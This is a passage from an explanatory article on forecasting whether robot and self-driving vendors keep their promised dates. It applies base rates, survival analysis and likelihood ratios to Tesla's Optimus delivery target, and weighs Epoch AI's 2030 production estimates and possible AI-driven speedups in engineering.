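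None of those nine promises came true on time, but that doesn't mean the chance is zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a chance of 1 ÷ 11, or 9 percent. Sorting the promises into groups also involves judgment. Aurora's 2024 promise of driverless trucks was for a first launch too, and adding it to this group as a success would raise the figure to 2 ÷ 12, or 17 percent.

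These percentages are rough. With 8 successes in 16 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 25 to 75 percent. Six of the 16 promises came from Tesla or Musk, so the cases aren't independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

The Green Book also describes a P90 value, which only one in ten comparable projects exceeds. These sixteen promises have no P90 value because three of them, or 19 percent, were never kept. Multiplying the vendor's date by any number therefore can't make a buyer 90 percent sure of delivery.

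Missed promises need different treatment depending on whether the company is still trying. Ford and Lyft gave up, so they count as failures at every multiple of the promised period. A program still under way counts as unmet up to the multiple it has reached and then drops out of the calculation, because nobody knows what happens next. This is the Kaplan–Meier method from medical research. Suppose that out of ten promises, companies keep two on time and three at 2 times the promised period, two are still under way and have reached only 1.5 times, and three are still unmet after 2 times. The chance of missing the original date is 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent. The two open cases then drop out, leaving six, of which three are still unmet at 2 times. The chance of being unmet at that point is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent, and the chance of delivery is 60 percent. Counting the two open cases as failures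 would give 50 percent, and ignoring them would give 63 percent.

### What an announcement is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much evidence should change the starting estimate, or prior. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 robot companies, 150 will deliver on time, so the prior is 15 percent. If 95 percent of the companies that will succeed announce a date, and 85 percent of those that will fail do too, about 143 successful companies and 723 failing ones make an announcement. The chance that a company that announced a date will deliver on time is then 143 ÷ 866, or about 16 percent. The announcement moves the estimate by about one percentage point because nearly every company makes one.

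Now suppose some of the companies sign contracts with penalties for late delivery. The signers include 60 percent of the companies that will succeed but only 10 percent of those that will fail, because most of the companies that will fail can see the risk. Among the signers, 90 succeed and 85 fail, so a signed contract raises the estimated chance of delivery from 15 to about 51 percent. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10 = 6, compared with 95 ÷ 85 = 1.1 for the announcement.

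The absence of a date can be stronger evidence than an announced one. In the same example, only 5 percent of the successful companies and 15 percent of the failing ones name no date, so a company that names none has about a 6 percent chance of delivering. The ratio also depends on who is speaking. Musk names dates regardless of the outcome, while Waymo's Dolgov tends to avoid them, so a date from Dolgov would be stronger evidence.

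The self-driving table contains only promises that companies announced, so its percentages already include the effect of announcing. A forecaster who starts from that table should not raise the estimate because the vendor has named a date. Only evidence that most companies in the table lacked should change the estimate.

### Ranking the evidence

The next table applies the same arithmetic to seven kinds of evidence, again with illustrative probabilities and a 15 percent prior.

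| Evidence | Seen if the vendor will deliver | Seen if it won't | Likelihood ratio | 15% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration video | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 16% |
| Dated target | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 16% |
| Priced order | 80% | 40% | 2 | 26% |
| Paid deployment | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 38% |
| Contract with penalties | 60% | 10% | 6 | 51% |
| Repeat purchase | 50% | 5% | 10 | 64% |
| Audited revenue from working robots | 40% | 2% | 20 | 78% |

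The ranking of the types of evidence matters more than the exact figures. A vendor risks very little by releasing a video or announcing a target. A priced order commits the buyer, but often not the vendor. Tesla began taking $50,000 deposits for its new Roadster sports car in 2017 and promised deliveries in 2020. At its December 2026 shareholder meeting, it expected them in 2028, so the deposits did not make the date reliable. A contract that makes the vendor pay for late delivery is much better evidence.

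A paid deployment shows that a customer thinks the robot is worth trying, though the customer may be paying for publicity or research. A repeat purchase is better evidence because the buyer knows how often the robot fails and how much help it needs, but it means less if the buyer owns shares in the vendor. Audited accounts are the strongest evidence because an outside firm has checked them and executives take a serious legal risk if they misstate them.

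The best evidence, audited revenue from repeat customers, also comes last, when the robot already works and a forecast is no longer needed. A buyer who has to decide earlier must rely on weaker evidence and should expect to remain uncertain.

Multiplying the three ratios (2, 3.5 and 10) would count much of the same information three times, because a customer who buys again has already placed an order and paid for a deployment. A cautious forecaster can instead use only the ratio for the strongest item.

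### Tesla's date for outside customers

To apply the method to Tesla's date, a forecaster first has to define success. A reasonable definition is that a company Musk doesn't control is paying to use Optimus robots by 31 December 2027. Without the condition on control, robots sent to SpaceX could count as an outside delivery, even though Tesla is negotiating a merger with SpaceX. Modern Robotics reports that the two companies have no agreement yet.

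The starting estimate depends on which past promises resemble this one. Lambert reported in October that Tesla still had to solve problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI, so the promises for a new kind of service are the closest match. Those give 9 to 17 percent, and the full list of sixteen gives 25 percent, so 15 percent is a fair compromise.

Tesla's original promise can be used to check the first estimate. In April 2024 Musk forecast deliveries to outside customers in 2025, so delivery at the end of 2027 would take 2.2 times as long as promised. Tesla has already taken about 1.55 times as long. Eight of the nine promises for a new service were still unmet at that point. One of the eight was met before 2.2 times the promised period, and another, from General Motors, at almost exactly 2.2. Depending on whether the General Motors case counts, that gives Tesla a 13 to 25 percent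 chance of delivering by the end of 2027, close to the first estimate.

Two pieces of evidence set Tesla apart. The first is that it has installed most of a costly production line, which raises the odds of on-time delivery. If Tesla would have done this by now in 90 percent of the cases where it delivers on time and 60 percent of those where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The second lowers the odds. Modern Robotics notes that Tesla has not opened orders or announced a price. If it would have done either by now in 30 percent of the on-time cases and 10 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio for having done neither is 70 ÷ 90, or 0.78.

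Likelihood ratios multiply odds, so the 15 percent converts to odds of 15 ÷ 85 = 0.176. Multiplying by the two ratios, 1.5 and 0.78, gives 0.206, or a probability of about 17 percent. The unfinished hands don't lower the estimate further, because they were already the reason for choosing the harder group of promises.

A contract with penalties, signed next spring, would raise the estimate to about 55 percent. Tesla has promised a video of Optimus doing tasks it wasn't programmed to do, but even an impressive video should barely change the estimate.

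Metaculus forecasters reached a similar figure for a related question. In June 2025, their median probability that Tesla would mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027 was 10 percent and the mean was 24 percent, which suggests that a minority was much more confident than the rest (Metaculus, 2024). The question was about production, which has since grown quickly, and did not require outside customers.

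A looser definition of delivery would change the answer a lot. Tesla planned to sell the Cybercab before the owners' software was finished. It could treat Optimus the same way and send a dozen robots to a friendly company with Tesla engineers beside them. Three of four robotaxi promises came true on time under the loosest definition, so even odds for such a token delivery would be reasonable. Musk has said nobody should expect large-scale sales in 2027.

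### Chaining the steps

Robots will take jobs only if they can do the work, makers build enough of them, the price is low enough, and employers install them and keep using them. A forecast of how many jobs they will take therefore needs a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and can't rely on one vendor's date alone.

In another example with illustrative numbers, a vendor might claim that by the end of 2030, half a million humanoids will be doing work people used to do.

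| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can do a useful range of jobs in time | 30% | 30% |
| The price is low enough | 80% | 24% |
| Makers build enough | 70% | 17% |
| Employers install and keep using them | 50% | 8% |

Someone who gave each of the four vendor claims a 90 percent chance would get 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, for all four. But a forecaster can also be too harsh. If each step had a 30 percent chance on its own, multiplying the four would give 0.8 percent, a tenth of the estimate in the table. That would be too low because success at one step makes the others more likely. Robots that could do useful work would attract buyers, whose money would pay for factories.

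Another mistake is to discount for the same problem twice. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74 percent chance that there would be a robot under $20,000 before 2030 that can learn new tasks from video. That figure already covers part of the capability step. It had risen from 45 percent in October 2025, so such forecasts can go out of date within a year.

Checking the steps against each other can expose impossible combinations. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for housework before 2031. Denain and Rivière write that the current supply of precision gears would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, and they consider a doubling by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 a reasonable minimum. At that minimum, makers could build roughly 5 million humanoids between 2027 and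 2030, and about two thirds of them would have to be sold for housework to match the forecast. Either gear production must grow faster or the sales estimate is too high.

A discounted timeline also depends on whether the steps overlap. If developing the software takes two years, building the factory one year and installing the robots one year, doing them in sequence takes four years, or eight if every step takes twice as long. A company that builds the factory while it finishes the software needs three years, or six after doubling. Tesla has chosen this faster route, at the risk of equipping a factory for a robot design that may change.

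### Epoch AI's numbers for 2030

Denain and Rivière show how to use a vendor's target in a serious estimate. They cut Agility's factory target of 10,000 robots a year to 60 percent, which leaves 6,000 from a 70,000-square-foot plant, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that rate, producing 10 million a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

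Comparing the discounted estimate with car plants, which make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, is more useful than the discount itself because the comparison doesn't depend on Agility. The discount would be far too small for forecasting what the plant will soon make, since its present output of 150 to 500 robots is 1.5 to 5 percent of its target. Whether 60 percent is reasonable depends on whether the reader wants to know what a full factory could produce or when this one will be full.

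Their range for humanoid output at the end of 2030 assumes that robots become much more capable, and demand surges, at the end of 2027. They estimated the range in two ways.

The outside-view estimate is based on past cases in which sudden demand sped up manufacturing. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. Across the most comparable cases, the surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The estimate assumes that humanoid output will reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold growth a year. After three years, output would be about 9 to 33 million a year, rounded to 10 to 30 million.

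For the inside view, they examined what would limit production. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries, so construction would take up much of 2028. Gear makers would have to expand at the same time. They concluded that making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year was clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million was plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck.

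Here the inside view gave the lower number, the reverse of the planning fallacy. Denain and Rivière had no robots to sell and were looking for obstacles. The starting point also looks sound. The trend for the last quarter of 2026 implies shipments of about 90,000 a year, and a year of doubling every nine months, the slower rate, would raise that to about 230,000.

Quoting 1.5 to 3 million as a forecast would be a mistake, because the range applies only if the surge happens, and the chance of that may be 15 percent. Even then, the number of robots built isn't the number of workers replaced. If half of 3 million robots did paid work and each did half as much as a person, they would replace the work of 750,000 people, out of the billions who do physical work.

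Epoch AI published a series of robotics questions on Metaculus with the report, so readers can put their own forecasts on record. A related Metaculus question, *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, concerns US employment compared with 2025. This question measures the eventual effect on jobs directly, and no vendor controls the answer.

### When discounting goes wrong

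Experts underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall, and a forecaster who discounted every vendor's claim would have made the same mistake. Costs fell by 15 percent a year in the 2010s. If a manufacturer had promised that rate and the forecaster had halved it to 7.5 percent, the forecaster would have expected costs to fall by 54 percent over the decade instead of about 80 percent. The forecast of the final cost would have been more than double the actual cost.

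Past delays can also lead forecasters to discount a robot vendor's claim too much. Up to 2021, the median self-driving promise took about 3.5 times as long as the company said. A forecaster who applied that multiple to Waymo's January 2026 plan for five more cities would have expected them in spring 2029, but Waymo had opened nine by September. The forecast would have been wrong because it used failed attempts to build a self-driving car to predict how fast a working one would spread.

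Dates that depend on a new ability therefore need a larger discount than claims about prices or about sales of existing robots. A correction should be able to raise a vendor's estimate as well as lower it.

The distinction between new abilities and expansions comes from promises whose outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on promises that have not yet come due, with the probabilities written down beforehand. If a forecaster gives each of fifty claims a 20 percent chance, about ten should come true.

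Vendors may also adapt to a standard discount. If every buyer doubles the promised time, a company that expects to need two years has a reason to promise one. Doubling then gives the right date for that company, but a company that honestly promises two years appears to need four. To reward accuracy, buyers would need to keep a separate record for each vendor.

### Could AI make the past a poor guide?

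All these corrections assume that future delays will resemble past ones. That would be wrong if AI made engineering much faster. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could help robot production grow 2 to 10 times faster than past industries did.

Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots run by AI could at first double about once a year, and eventually in days or weeks. The latest doubling took six years. One of its estimates of the initial rate is based on American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half the worth of its physical capital. At that rate, factories that made only more factories and machines would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The estimate assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so it describes what might happen after the present delays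 end.

The 2026 evidence is mixed. AI writes most of the code at leading labs, its progress has beaten most forecasts, and teaching a robot arm a complicated assembly job now takes hours. Humanoid production has kept doubling about every six months. But Tesla still postponed Optimus deliveries, even though it has more AI expertise than most robot makers and reported a 69 percent rise in research spending in the third quarter. Optimus's remaining problems include gears that wear out and fingers that break. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones again after the company changed the software.

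How much AI can help depends on what is causing the delay. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant considers a world where AI is good enough to operate today's robot bodies, so the remaining question is how many there are. Another replies that today's humanoids are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. Better software could make thousands of existing robots useful at once, unless their hands are the limit, in which case somebody has to design, test and build new ones.

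The time AI saves depends on how much of a project is design and programming. Suppose AI makes those tasks ten times faster but doesn't speed up testing, tooling or construction. If they take 30 percent of a 14-month project, the project shrinks to 73 percent of its length, or about 10 months. If they take 70 percent, it shrinks to 37 percent, or about 5 months. Checking that a robot hand survives a year of work is hard to speed up, although engineers can test several hands at once and wear them faster than normal.

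A forecaster can allow for the possibility that AI speeds up engineering without discarding the record. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI halves the time such projects take. Halving the times for the nine promises of a new service would raise the share kept by the promised date from 9 to 27 percent, with Laplace's correction. A 20 percent chance of that halving raises the forecast from 9 to 13 percent. By twice the promised time, which for Tesla's outside deliveries is March 2029, the same calculation raises the chance from 27 to 35 percent, so the possibility of faster engineering changes the longer forecast more than the one for 2027. These increases may be too large, since Musk expects AI to transform engineering and may already have assumed its help when he named the date.
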